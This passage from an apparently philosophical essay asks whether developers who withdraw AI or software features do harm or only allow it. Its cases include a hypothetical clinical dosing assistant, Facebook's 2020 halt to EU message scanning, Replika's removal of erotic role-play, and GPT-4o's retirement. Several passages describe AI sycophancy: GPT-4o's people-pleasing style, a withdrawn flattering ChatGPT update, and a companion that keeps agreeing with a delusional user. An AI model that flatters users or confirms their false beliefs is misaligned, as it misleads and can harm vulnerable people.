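Giving rise to cost is a more useful category for software, but its application depends on what we imagine taking away. If we take away only the developer's decision to switch off the dosing answers, the clinics keep their assistant, so the developer gives rise to cost. If we take away the developer altogether, the clinics never had an assistant, and only those that gave up something else for it, such as a telephone line to a pharmacist, would have been better off. Bob's car raises the same problem. If he had never come up the road, his car would not have been there to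 shield Victor. Barry and Øverland count Bob's case as giving rise to cost, so they must be imagining that he disappears and leaves his car behind. We can easily imagine that with a car, but a hosted assistant would not last long without the company that runs it.

### When blame affects the description

The experiments by Barry and colleagues that supported a third category used versions of these cart cases with equal harm, so that only the way it came about would differ. Besides Push, Stay Back and Remove, they used Interpose, in which Tom could get out of the cart's way, but John blocks him by putting a rock on the ground, and the cart injures Tom.

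In a software counterpart to Interpose, a developer would switch off its dosing answers and also stop clinics from moving their records to a rival's assistant. It would be blocking the clinics' escape as well as removing their protection.

The authors also had support from experiments in which nobody is to blame. Phillip Wolff showed people computer simulations of a boat and a bank of fans in a shallow pool and asked them to describe what happened. Their answers fitted his theory, which predicted "cause" when the fans drove the boat somewhere it was not already heading and "enable" when the fans helped it along. So people seem to distinguish enabling from causing even when they have no moral reason to.

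However, moral judgement affects whether people describe behaviour as doing or allowing. Cushman and colleagues found that people were readier to describe behaviour as doing harm when it was morally bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a study of end-of-life decisions by Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues (2020), which concluded that normative features determine whether people see behaviour as doing or allowing. That could affect how people describe a doctor who turns off a ventilator.

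This brings back the worry about circularity, because people may call an act killing only because they already think it wrong. Barry and Øverland found a similar instability in Remove, where people are much more willing to say that Sue does harm if she knows that Bill will be badly hurt and she could easily have left the rock alone. In Push, they say that she does harm regardless of what she knew.

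McMahan treats the influence of blame as a mistake and corrects for it in the case of the mother who doesn't feed her baby. Cushman and colleagues are less worried, because moral judgement also affects what people say about causes and intentions, and we don't give up the ideas of cause and intention. Colombo thinks empirical and normative expectations are built into how we draw the distinction, and that there may not always be a fact of the matter about where the line falls.

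Woollard's account suggests that our description of a removal should depend on who has a claim to the barrier, but not on the motives of the person who removes it. We can test our reactions by keeping the claims fixed and changing the motive. One developer might switch off its hosted dosing answers because it fears a fatal mistake, and another might do so to push clinics onto a more expensive plan. Many people would say that only the second harmed the clinics. But the clinics had the same claim to the answers in both cases, so these people are probably reacting to greed. Greed is a good reason to criticise the second developer, but critics can do so without calling what it did a harm rather than a failure to help.

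### Weakened and contaminated barriers

Developers often make a system less capable without removing it. The closest philosophical discussion is about pregnancy. In *Can You Do Harm to Your Fetus?*, Kingma and Woollard (2024) object to condemning a pregnant woman under the rule against doing harm simply because her behaviour damaged her fetus. They call this a "justificatory bypass" because it leaves out the question of what she owes the fetus.

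Kingma and Woollard point out that a pregnant woman's body is a barrier that protects and nourishes the fetus. If she doesn't take vitamins, she fails to act, but if she smokes, she changes her own body so that it protects the fetus less well. They call some such changes contaminating a barrier, and think these changes differ from ordinary harming because they affect the victim only through the victim's use of the barrier. If nobody were using it, she could do what she liked to it without hurting anyone else. Kingma and Woollard think a woman who intends to continue her pregnancy has special obligations to the fetus, but that critics have to argue for particular obligations.

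In *Non-Standard Doing of Harm Without a Justificatory Bypass* (2026), the philosophers Phil Reed and David Hershenov and several colleagues reply. Hershenov argues that a pregnant woman whose body supplies less oxygen than before is giving the fetus weaker protection, while one who passes on a toxin adds a threat that her body was never protecting it from. He imagines a modern Medici who builds up a tolerance to arsenic and then gives her enemy a blood transfusion. Her blood is keeping him alive, but she is plainly poisoning him. Reed makes a similar point about ownership, arguing that a man who beats someone to death with his own shield has still done harm.

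Another contributor mentions thalidomide, a drug that doctors once prescribed for morning sickness. A single dose of 50 milligrams can cause birth defects. He thinks nobody would take seriously a regulator who defended the drug by saying that it only contaminated a barrier. Kingma and Woollard could accept that no pregnant woman should take thalidomide, since they argue only that the ordinary rule against harming does not settle the matter by itself. But the example suggests that owning a barrier is a much weaker defence for sending a new threat through it than for letting it weaken.

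Both kinds of change can happen to the dosing assistant. Suppose nurses misread the printed table a hundred times a year and the assistant catches ninety of the mistakes. To save money, the developer moves it to a smaller model that catches only sixty. This weakens the protection, because thirty more wrong doses get through each year. But nurses made all of those mistakes, and the clinics are still safer than they would be with the table alone. Now suppose instead that an update makes the assistant read weights in pounds as kilograms, so that it more than doubles the dose for a child whose nurse had read the table correctly. Here the developer has introduced a new threat. Running the assistant on its own computers is no defence, just as it was no defence for the Medici that her blood was her own.

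Some restrictions are harder to classify. Suppose that a developer's lawyers are worried about liability, so it stops the assistant from warning nurses that a dose looks too high, but the assistant still puts a green tick beside every prescription. Although the restriction only removes an ability, a nurse may now take the tick to mean that a dangerous dose is safe, and give it when she would otherwise have checked. A weakened assistant can therefore be more dangerous than none. When the dosing answers disappear, the nurse knows to use the table, but she has no way to see that an assistant has started to miss a third of the mistakes it used to catch. A developer that reduces an ability has to tell users before it can say that it is merely helping them less.

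### What could make an ability the user's

In Woollard's account, a victim's claim to a barrier must rest on something other than need. Otherwise almost nothing would belong to anyone, since someone else usually needs it more. The clinics with no pharmacist need the dosing answers most. That may be a strong reason for the developer to keep helping them, but it does not make the answers theirs.

*Purchase.* Buying something is the clearest way to get a claim to it. A clinic that has bought a device with the assistant installed is like Victor with his own car, or the patient whose spectacles the health service may not take back. The clinic bought the assistant as it was on the day of the sale, so the developer may decline to supply improvements.

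A subscription is more like a rental. On Woollard's definition, if Bob rented his car to Victor for a week, Victor would have the special say over it for that week, and Bob would seem to do harm by taking it back early. But a hosted assistant also needs computing and maintenance every day, which makes it more like a hired driver than a hired car. A driver who quits halfway through the week breaks his contract, but he doesn't take away anything that belonged to the customer. In the discussion of Kingma and Woollard, Stephen Kershnar describes two machines that keep a fetus alive. He classes a woman's turning off the first as killing, even though she owns it. The second runs only if she gains weight and gives it blood every five days, and he classes her stopping as letting die. Most hosted software falls between these machines, since it can run unattended for weeks but still costs the company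 money.

A clinic's claim also depends on the wording of its contract. A clinic that has paid for dosing answers until December has a claim to them, but one that has paid for whatever features the developer decides to offer has no claim to any particular feature.

*Promise.* Suppose Bob tells Victor that his car will stay where it is until the rescuers arrive, and Victor sends away a friend who had offered to park a van there. Bob then drives off. The promise may not make the car Victor's, but Bob now needs a better reason to leave, because Victor would have had the van if he had not believed Bob. A developer that publicly promises to support dosing answers until 2028 is in a similar position. The notice periods that AI companies publish are much smaller promises, since sixty days' notice gives a customer a claim to only sixty more days of use.

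Two years of dosing answers would not by themselves give clinics a claim to a third, just as Woollard's villagers had lived on your money for over a year and still had no claim to the rest of it. One might reply that people come to take a service for granted, and that its absence then counts as part of the harm, like the absence of oxygen from a room. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews shows the danger of this idea with a town where nearly everyone goes to church on Sunday and expects everyone else to go. If you never go and your absence leads to some harm, you might count as having done that harm simply because other people expected you. In the same way, users could gain a claim to a developer's computers just by getting used to them.

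The reviewer also distinguishes cases where expectations matter from cases where they don't. When a leading actor doesn't turn up, the performance fails because other people acted on the expectation that he would. When a man ruins his teeth by not brushing them, nobody's expectations play any part. Clinics that gave up their telephone line are like the rest of the cast, because they acted on an expectation that other clinics merely had. Long use therefore seems to matter mostly when it has led people to give something up, and more so if the provider encouraged them to.

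Hershenov gives an example in which the provider caused the need. Dr Frankenstein makes a creature with a broken neck, and moving the creature would kill it. Hershenov thinks the creature may stay in the laboratory until it heals, although it has no general right to be there. A developer that persuaded clinics to close their telephone lines might similarly owe them the use of its computers until the lines work again, and nothing after that.

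### Conventions that do not exist yet

A society's rules can give people a claim to something they don't own. A landlord usually has no duty to rent you a room, but once you have lived there for a while, many legal systems require the landlord to give you notice before ending the tenancy. AI services have few settled rules of this kind. Woollard's work on driverless cars helps explain why such rules matter morally as well as legally.

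If a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver is too frightened to swerve, we say she did harm, although she did nothing. Woollard thinks that we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body, and that this may be partly a convention too familiar to notice. Nobody has quite the same relationship to a driverless car. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard argues that there must still be some constraint on what such cars do, though she thinks its exact form is unsettled. For example, a driverless car rushing a passenger to hospital should stop for a pedestrian trapped in the road, even if the passenger will die as a result.

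Permission to allow harm is more relevant to restrictions. Woollard thinks people are often free not to rescue others mainly because their bodies belong to them. She discusses a case by Geoff Keeling in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist, which would kill him. Woollard sets aside whether this would be permissible and asks whether it could be required. Requiring it of a human driver would be too demanding, but an empty driverless car has no driver whose body is at stake. She thinks it would not be too demanding to make cars minimise deaths as a condition of being allowed on the road, provided that people generally agreed that the car may intervene, the law protected its makers and the technical problems were manageable. Her reason is that our permission to refuse the use of our other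 resources is much weaker than our permission to refuse the use of our bodies, and depends more on convention.

A developer's computers are resources of this weaker kind. A society could therefore require developers that sell AI for clinical use to keep the service running for six months after they announce a closure, or to find the clinics a substitute. The clinics would then have a claim that did not depend on need, and cutting them off early would be closer to taking Victor's car. On Hall's view, claims to resources usually arise this way.

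Woollard also points out that programmers have to program the car to behave in some way when the motorcyclist skids, so requiring it to intervene demands no more action from them than requiring it not to, unless one is technically harder. Similarly, a developer has to decide what its assistant will do when a nurse types in a child's weight, and it designs a refusal as much as it designs an answer. It would be hard to justify a refusal by saying that the developer had not acted.

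Rules that protect existing users could also leave other people without help. If a developer had to keep a clinical service running for a year after its last sale, it might decide not to launch one. Clinics that would gladly have accepted two years of dosing answers with no guarantee of a third year would then get no answers.

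## Message scanning switched off in Europe

The clinics in the dosing example chose their assistant and could complain to its developer when it stopped, but some automated systems protect people who were never customers. Companies that run messaging services can check private messages for images of child sexual abuse and report what they find. This can help the children in the images, who have no say in what the company does and seldom know about the scanning.

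In December 2020 Facebook switched off some of these checks in the European Union, saying a change in privacy law left it no choice. Other companies subject to the same law kept theirs running.

### What the scanning did

Companies find known abuse images by hash matching. Software turns each verified image into a hash, a digital fingerprint that nobody can convert back into the picture, and child protection organisations keep databases of these hashes. When a user sends a photo, the company's software computes its hash and checks it for a match. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes PhotoDNA as the most widely used tool of this kind. Facebook also had its own tools for matching photos and videos.

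Hash matching can't find images that nobody has verified yet. To detect those, companies use classifiers, programs that learn from past examples to estimate whether something belongs to a category. Some software also looks for signs of grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. It may search the text of messages or only the traffic data, such as who wrote to whom and when.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook shuts off some child abuse detection tools following EU privacy directive*, Facebook scanned messages on Messenger and Instagram for grooming and for images that investigators had not yet logged. In its *Position on the draft Interim CSAM derogation* (2021), Facebook said that it sometimes limited what a suspicious account could do instead of reporting it, for instance by stopping it from messaging minors.

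### Why Facebook stopped and others did not

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. It did not cover messaging apps, web-based email or internet calls until 21 December 2020, when a new telecommunications code widened its scope. The directive had no exception for companies looking for child abuse. The Commission had proposed a temporary exception in September 2020, but lawmakers did not agree on it in time.

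Aura Salla, Facebook's head of EU affairs, announced the company's response in *Changes to Facebook Messaging Services in Europe* (2020), writing that the directive prohibited messaging services from using data to detect child abuse material and that Facebook wanted the law changed so that it could resume detection. The BBC's *Facebook child abuse detection hit by new EU rules* reported that the change affected only messaging, not everything people uploaded to Facebook, and did not apply in the UK.

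Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox and Yubo said they would keep scanning, and Snap joined them a day later. The directive did not mention scanning for child abuse, so its effect was open to interpretation. Facebook's reading was reasonable, since the Commission and child safety experts had also said that the directive gave no legal basis for these tools. But six other companies accepted the legal risk, so it is hard to believe that Facebook had no choice.

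### The 58 percent fall

Much of the evidence about what happened next comes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. US law does not require companies to search for abuse material (*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, 2024), but they must report any they become aware of to NCMEC, which passes the reports to police forces around the world.

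NCMEC (2022) compared reports concerning the EU in the weeks before and after 21 December 2020. Reports fell by 46 percent in the first three weeks, 51 percent in the first six and 58 percent in the first eighteen, which ended in late April 2021. The first three weeks included Christmas and New Year, but the holidays can't explain a fall that kept growing into the spring.

The annual number of reports that NCMEC made available to EU countries also fell by 47 percent, from 1,046,350 in 2020 to 555,831 in 2021, while its worldwide total rose by 35 percent.

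NCMEC says that many factors may affect such data, but believes that the legal change caused the fall. Facebook's decision to stop scanning is the most likely explanation for most of it. *Facebook will stop scan for child sexual abuse material*, by ECPAT, a network that campaigns against child sexual exploitation, calls the company the largest single source of reports to NCMEC. But the published percentages don't separate Facebook from the companies that kept scanning.

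None of this shows that more children were abused. Companies file reports when they find something, so if a company stops looking, reports fall even when abuse stays the same. The number of reports can also change for reasons unrelated to scanning or abuse. According to the NZ Herald, NCMEC later asked companies to bundle related reports so that one widely shared image would not generate a large number of them, and it expected the raw count to fall as a result.

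The gap could still have harmed children. Police may have missed children whom a report would have led them to, and images that software would have blocked may have kept circulating. Nobody has measured either effect, so although the EU lost more than half of its reports for several months, we don't know how many children would have been safer with them.

### A temporary exemption

Negotiators reached a deal on 29 April 2021, and an exemption from parts of the directive took effect on 2 August. It allowed companies to scan for child abuse but did not require them to. In 2024 lawmakers extended it to 3 April 2026 because they had still not agreed on a permanent law.

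The Commission proposed extending the exemption a second time, by two years. According to Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires*, the European Parliament backed a shorter and narrower version on 11 March 2026, but talks with the national governments failed and the exemption ran out. A few days before it expired, Catherine De Bolle, the head of the EU police agency Europol, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations.

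This time Facebook's parent company, Meta, did not stop. In *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (2026), a joint statement on Microsoft's website, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap called the lapse irresponsible and said they would continue voluntary action on their messaging services. NCMEC announced that platforms were "no longer able" to detect abuse material voluntarily in the EU, which is hard to reconcile with that promise. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and works to remove them, gave a more careful account in *EU Failure on Child Safety*, saying that the law did not explicitly prohibit detection during the gap but that companies were unsure what they could lawfully do.

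The gap lasted until 31 July 2026, when a new exemption came into force. The exemption runs until 3 April 2028 and excludes messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and receiver can read. There appear to be no published figures on how the 2026 gap affected reports. The 58 percent figure from 2020 is a poor guide because the largest source of reports stopped scanning that year but said it would keep scanning in 2026.

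Much like a ventilator on a timer, the exemption ended without a repeal, on a date that lawmakers had set two years earlier. But the companies still had to decide whether to stop scanning, and at least four decided to keep going. So help that depends on a legal permission can continue after the permission expires.

### Protection for people who never signed up

Facebook's decision to stop scanning was clearly a withdrawal of aid for some children. NCMEC gives the example of a boy in Germany whose guardian abused him in infancy. Technology companies have detected and removed images of the abuse more than 1,900 times. Scanning was already helping him, and each service that stopped scanning took away part of that help. For children who had not yet been abused or approached, Facebook was withholding help it would otherwise have given later.

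On McMahan's test, Facebook allowed harm rather than doing it, even in the boy's case. The protection was already working, but Facebook had provided it and had to keep supplying computers, up-to-date software and staff to check what the software found. Woollard's test gives the same result, because the scanners ran on Facebook's own machines and the children had no claim to them, having neither bought anything nor been promised anything by Facebook.

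Unlike the clinics that reorganized around the dosing assistant, the children also had not rearranged their lives around the scanning. If withdrawing help is worse than withholding it only because people have come to rely on it, Facebook's decision to stop scanning seems no worse than never having scanned.

But other people may have relied on the scanning on the children's behalf. A police force that receives thousands of reports a year from technology companies might assign fewer officers to finding abusers by other means. If the reports then stopped, the force would find fewer children than if it had never received any, and the children would suffer for a decision the police had made. It is unclear whether any European force cut back in this way. If one did, a company that knew about it would have had a reason to warn the police well before it stopped scanning, even though warning the children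 would have been useless.

Facebook's other messaging service, WhatsApp, has had end-to-end encryption since 2016, so the company could not scan the contents of its messages, although it used other signals such as user reports. If one child's abuser had begun sharing pictures of the child on Messenger in 2019, and another's had done the same on WhatsApp, the first child would have lost protection in December 2020 that the second had never had. It would be odd to say that Facebook had wronged only the first. Someone who thinks Facebook should have kept scanning Messenger has to explain why it did not owe the same help to the child on WhatsApp, and the answer will probably concern the value of encryption rather than the fact that only one service had been scanning.

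Lawmakers are harder to classify. If they had banned the scanning outright, they would look more like the jumper's enemy than the firefighter on McMahan's test, because they had not provided it. But NCMEC itself says the effect on scanning was unintended, and lawmakers have an authority that the enemy lacks. They were also protecting the users whose messages the companies were reading, who had a claim of their own.

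### Privacy and false accusations

Unlike a safety net, which usually intrudes on no one, scanning has to intrude on nearly everyone. An early draft of the exemption would have allowed companies to examine only messages that already gave concrete grounds for suspicion. Facebook objected that its tools had to scan broadly before they could find such grounds. The protection therefore depends on examining the messages of people who have done nothing wrong. Facebook's ownership of the computers did not give it ownership of its users' privacy. In Woollard's boulder case, it is as if the car shielding Victor belonged to thousands of strangers who had never agreed to leave it there.

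Some of these people may also be falsely accused. The European Parliament's 2021 draft would have limited errors to one in 50 billion communications, which Facebook called unachievable. On a hypothetical service that carries ten billion messages a day, that limit would allow one mistake every five days, while an error rate of one in a million would produce 10,000 mistakes a day.

People disagree about how accurate the reports are. A spokesperson for the Swiss federal police said just under 10 percent of about 9,000 reports in a year were relevant to a criminal case. NCMEC's staff checked the reports it had made available to the Swiss police in 2020 and estimated that at least 63 percent of those based on images contained graphic abuse material. Both figures could be right, since a report can contain a genuine abuse image without giving the Swiss police a crime to prosecute.

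Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, reviews the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) in his *Chat control evaluation report*. The social app Yubo reported error rates for new images and grooming of 20 percent in 2023 and 13 percent in 2024. These rates exclude human review, so some mistakes may never have reached the police, though an employee may have read the private messages. The Commission could not establish a clear link between companies' reports and convictions, and found the data insufficient to say definitively whether the exemption was proportionate. It still concluded that nothing indicated the exemption was disproportionate, which Breyer calls an argument from ignorance.

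The distinction between doing and allowing harm counts in favour of stopping the scanning. A company that wrongly reports a father for a photo of his baby in the bath harms him, while a company that doesn't scan allows an abuser to do harm. If doing harm is harder to justify, scanning needs a stronger defence than not scanning. Supporters have one, since a wrongly flagged user can complain and clear his name, whereas a child whom nobody finds may suffer for years. But the strength of that defence depends on how many children the reports help, which the Commission could not say.

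Privacy and false accusations were also reasons never to start scanning. Under the equivalence thesis, if they justified Facebook's decision to stop scanning in 2020, they would equally have justified a decision never to start.

EU lawmakers came close to this view in their 2026 *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC*. They wrote that limits on privacy "cannot be justified merely on the grounds that" companies were already scanning before the directive applied to them. But the regulation favours companies that already scan. A company that wants to start scanning must first consult the data protection authorities. A company that was already scanning without having consulted them may continue for eight months, provided it begins the consultation within a month and cooperates.

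Letting existing services keep scanning while new ones wait makes sense for the companies already doing it, which would otherwise have to shut down a working system and start it again. It is harder to defend to the children. If a new service has an equally good scanner and must wait eight months to turn it on, the children it would have found in that time lose as much as they would if an existing service had stopped.

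## Replika and GPT-4o: features taken from existing users

Most of the children helped by message scanning never knew it existed, so they could hardly protest when it stopped. When the developer of Replika, an AI companion app, removed a feature in February 2023, users knew what they had lost, and their protests led the developer to restore it for some of them within two months.

The developer, Luka, markets Replika as a companion who cares. Basic conversation was free, but a subscription ($19.99 a month or $299.99 for life) let users choose a relationship such as friend, partner or spouse, and included erotic role-play. Roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

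### Replika's cut-off date

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its global annual revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning users. Companions that had answered sexual messages in kind now replied with blunt requests to change the subject.

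One user, Travis Butterworth, had spent three years with a companion called Lily Rose and had "married" it in the app. According to Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023), the chatbot began to rebuff him one day in early February. The Decoder reported that Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, cited ethical and safety concerns. Some users found that the new filter also blocked non-erotic affection. Volunteer moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

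On 24 March Kuyda announced that anyone who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version, an option not offered to people who joined later. TweakTown's *Erotic roleplay AI chatbot users get sexually charged conversations back* quotes a post in which she wrote that the only way to make up for users' loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

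Luka therefore treated withdrawing the feature as worse than withholding it. It let adults who had joined before 1 February have erotic role-play back, but did not offer it to those who joined later. Kuyda's reason was that the change had hurt people, which could not apply to someone who had never had the feature.

The equivalence test that Wilkinson and colleagues propose for doctors would count against this policy. Luka would not offer role-play to a new user who was otherwise just like an existing one, so by that test it should not have restored the feature for the existing one. Defenders of the test could still accept the policy if existing users had built part of their lives around role-play, much as Ursin says patients build plans around a treatment. But a sign-up date is a crude way to identify those users, because someone who had joined on 31 January and never tried role-play could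 still switch back.

The sign-up date also did not address the Italian regulator's complaint about minors. A fifteen-year-old who joined in January was no safer than one who joined in March, so protecting minors depended entirely on the age checks.

### What the removal did to users

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 101 people from Replika forums on Reddit. They felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, and only close family scored higher. People who join such forums are probably among the app's most devoted users, so the typical user may be less attached.

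To study the removal itself, the researchers collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika forums in January and February 2023. Of these, 3,072 were from before 3 February and 9,721 from after it. Software that classifies text by emotional tone counted about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the removal, and 60 positive and 141 negative afterwards. The share of negative posts did not rise at the same time of year in 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the change.

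The researchers also searched for phrases that suggest mental health problems, such as "I feel alone". These appeared in 4 posts before the removal and 63 after it, a rise from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of posts. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this fivefold increase as causal evidence that changing an app can damage users' mental health, but De Freitas and colleagues say that the Reddit data cannot establish causation.

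The increase is also small, at about 50 posts, since at the earlier rate the 9,721 later posts would have included about 13 with such phrases. Unhappy users had more reason than contented ones to write in those weeks. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, though 32 blamed a change in the companion. The data end before Luka restored the feature, so they can't show whether restoring it helped.

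Money also mattered to users. The word "refund" appeared in 3 posts before the removal and 321 after it. Someone who had paid $299.99 for a lifetime subscription, partly for the role-play, had a claim as a paying customer, as well as one based on attachment. Luka had a commercial reason to satisfy these users, regardless of its view of their grief.

De Freitas and colleagues tested Luka's remedy, letting users go back to the old version, in an experiment with 320 users of AI companions. Each person imagined an update to their companion and rated how much they would mourn the original on a 100-point scale. The average was 51 among people who imagined that their companion had turned cold, and 39 if the company let them go back. Among people who imagined an unchanged companion, it was 8, or 16 if the company offered a way back, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden change. If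 real users respond the same way, restoring a feature repairs only part of the damage, but participants were predicting their feelings and may have predicted wrongly.

In another experiment, 302 users imagined updates that improved their companion. Some imagined that it could now talk to more than 8,000 other people at once and was in love with over 600 of them. They agreed that the new version was technically more capable, but their average mourning score was 40, compared with 14 for people who imagined no change. So a developer can take something away from users by adding an ability. These users would miss their relationship with a particular character, and a list of features would not show that loss.

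### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI pointed to improvements when it retired GPT-4o, a model that some ChatGPT users loved for its warmth. It had first removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after strong pushback from users (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that some subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. OpenAI had since given newer models more personality and let users adjust their warmth, so it thought it could now retire GPT-4o. It also wanted to focus on the models that most people used.

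More time helps users who have to move a large collection of notes and prompts to another model, but it does much less for those who simply miss the old one. OpenAI offered them a newer model with adjustable warmth, though the Replika experiments give some reason to doubt that a more capable replacement would console everyone.

Existing users prompted OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, but unlike Luka, OpenAI did not single them out when it restored access. It gave the model back to paying subscribers, whether or not they had depended on it. A free user who had talked to GPT-4o every evening for a year had to subscribe to get it back, and someone who had never used it could get it the same way.

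OpenAI's evidence that few people would miss GPT-4o was that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day, or 100,000 people in every hundred million. If the figure includes free users, who could not choose the model, the share among people who had the choice was higher. Those who still preferred it after almost six months with newer models were probably the most attached to it.

The restoration gave users those six months to adjust, but they learned the end date only in the last two weeks, which made the period less useful than if the date had been set at the start. OpenAI treats organisations somewhat better. Those whose work relies on an older model can switch on access to some older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

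OpenAI gave no safety reason for the retirement, although there was cause for concern. The Decoder describes GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* describes how a system with this tendency can do harm over weeks of use by confirming the beliefs of someone prone to delusions. This explains how GPT-4o could have harmed people, but not how many it harmed.

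OpenAI also left GPT-4o available to software firms through its API. That would be hard to explain if the company had retired the model for being dangerous, unless it expected those firms to add their own safeguards.

The warmth that users wanted back may be hard to separate from the flattery. In December 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which its models had to continue old conversations that might already be sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 only 10 percent. Anthropic attributed the results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy, since it had trained Haiku to push back more and testers sometimes found this excessive. A developer that removes a model for being too agreeable may therefore also remove what its most loyal users value.

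### Stopping in stages

Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, took a feature away more gradually. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and keep lowering the limit (Fortune, 2025). About a tenth of its 20 million users would lose the feature, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). They would still be able to make images and reread their old chats, as EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* noted, and the company was working on other creative tools for them.

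Character.AI explained that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Several lawsuits had alleged that the app played a role in suicides and mental health problems among teenagers. Futurism pointed out that the company did not mention these lawsuits in its announcement or cite any safety research of its own.

Unlike Luka, Character.AI made no exception for existing users when it decided that teenagers should not have open-ended chat. This fits the equivalence thesis. Character.AI did give existing users notice and end their access gradually. A developer can accept that it needs no stronger reason to withdraw a feature than to withhold it, and still think that withdrawing requires more care.

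A gradual end makes sense when stopping suddenly is dangerous and a few more weeks of use add little risk, which is why doctors taper alprazolam. A two-hour daily limit is a real reduction for a teenager who chats for five hours a day, but one who chats for half an hour would notice nothing at first. If a teenager's conversations with a character have turned to suicide, continuing them for another four weeks may not be safe, even at two hours a day. The developer could cut off the riskiest conversations at once and taper the rest, if it could tell them apart.

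Anthropic's exclusion of minors from its chatbot Claude differs from these cases in that the rule was not new. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) already required users to be at least 18. The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026), a blog post that drew on complaints on the forum Hacker News, nevertheless reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had just made Claude unavailable to minors. In December 2025 the company said it had the rule because younger users are at greater risk from conversations with chatbots, and that it disabled accounts once it had confirmed that they belonged to minors. By May 2026, according to *Age assurance on Claude*, it was disabling accounts on signs that the user might be a minor, and reinstating them if the user passed an age check run by another company.

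So the change in 2026 appears to have been mainly in enforcement. A sixteen-year-old who had used Claude for chemistry homework for a year would still lose help they were receiving, so the restriction is a withdrawal. But Anthropic had never offered them that help, and they had declared themselves an adult to get it. Character.AI's teenagers had a stronger complaint, because the company had built a version of its service for them, which invited them to rely on it.

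The loss can still harm the sixteen-year-old, whose access ends all at once. Anthropic does let other organisations build products for minors on its models, provided they add safeguards such as age verification. Adults whom the system mistakes for minors also lose access until they submit a selfie, an identity document or proof from an age-checking app.

### What developers owe people who depend on them

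People can depend on an AI system materially, for practical tasks, or emotionally, for comfort or company. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel and colleagues propose that a developer that makes people materially dependent on its service and then discontinues it has duties to those people.

If the developer of the dosing assistant had such duties, it could not rely on its contract alone. The longer the clinics had used the assistant, the more help they might need, since nurses can lose skill at a task they no longer do themselves. Emotional dependence is harder to remedy, because another chatbot may not replace Lily Rose the way a pharmacist can replace a dosing assistant.

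Benjamin Lange, a philosopher in Munich, goes further in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has discretion over another person's important interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange thinks an assistant's developer can become a fiduciary when people use the assistant over a long period. The developer controls how the assistant behaves and designs it to seem to act for its users, who have little way to protect themselves against the developer's choices.

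Lange derives four duties from this relationship. Loyalty requires the developer to put users' welfare ahead of its interest in keeping them engaged. Care requires it to look for harms that build up too slowly for users to notice. Candour requires it to give users advance notice of important changes, with reasons and time to adjust, and preferably a copy of their history to keep. Good faith limits the reasons for which the developer may change the assistant.

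Luka was not candid when it removed role-play without warning. Character.AI did much better by giving a date, publishing its reason and letting users access their old chats.

Good faith is one reason to treat withdrawing as worse than withholding. Lange thinks developers are largely free to design a new assistant, because people sign up for it as it is, but have no authority to impose a new design on people who signed up for an old one. On this view, Luka was free to offer new users a non-sexual companion, but needed more justification for imposing one on existing users.

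Lange exempts changes that the law requires, that prevent abuse, or that protect minors and third parties, provided that this is the developer's real reason. The Italian order gave Luka such a reason to keep minors away from sexual content, but a weaker one to remove role-play for adults in Denver.

Some scholars would reject the whole approach because they see fiduciary duties as just the terms the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained over them. An AI company could then say that users had accepted terms like Anthropic's in 2024, which reserved the right to discontinue its services at any time without notice, though the company promised to try to give some. Lange replies that fiduciary law often holds people to what they have led others to rely on, even if their contracts disclaim it. He also limits his claim to developer-hosted assistants that people use over time, which excludes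 models they run on their own computers.

### When the feature itself does harm

Suppose a lonely man believes that his neighbours are poisoning him, and his AI companion keeps agreeing. The developer plans to make the companion more sceptical. The man has paid for it, talks to it for hours a day and begs the developer not to change it.

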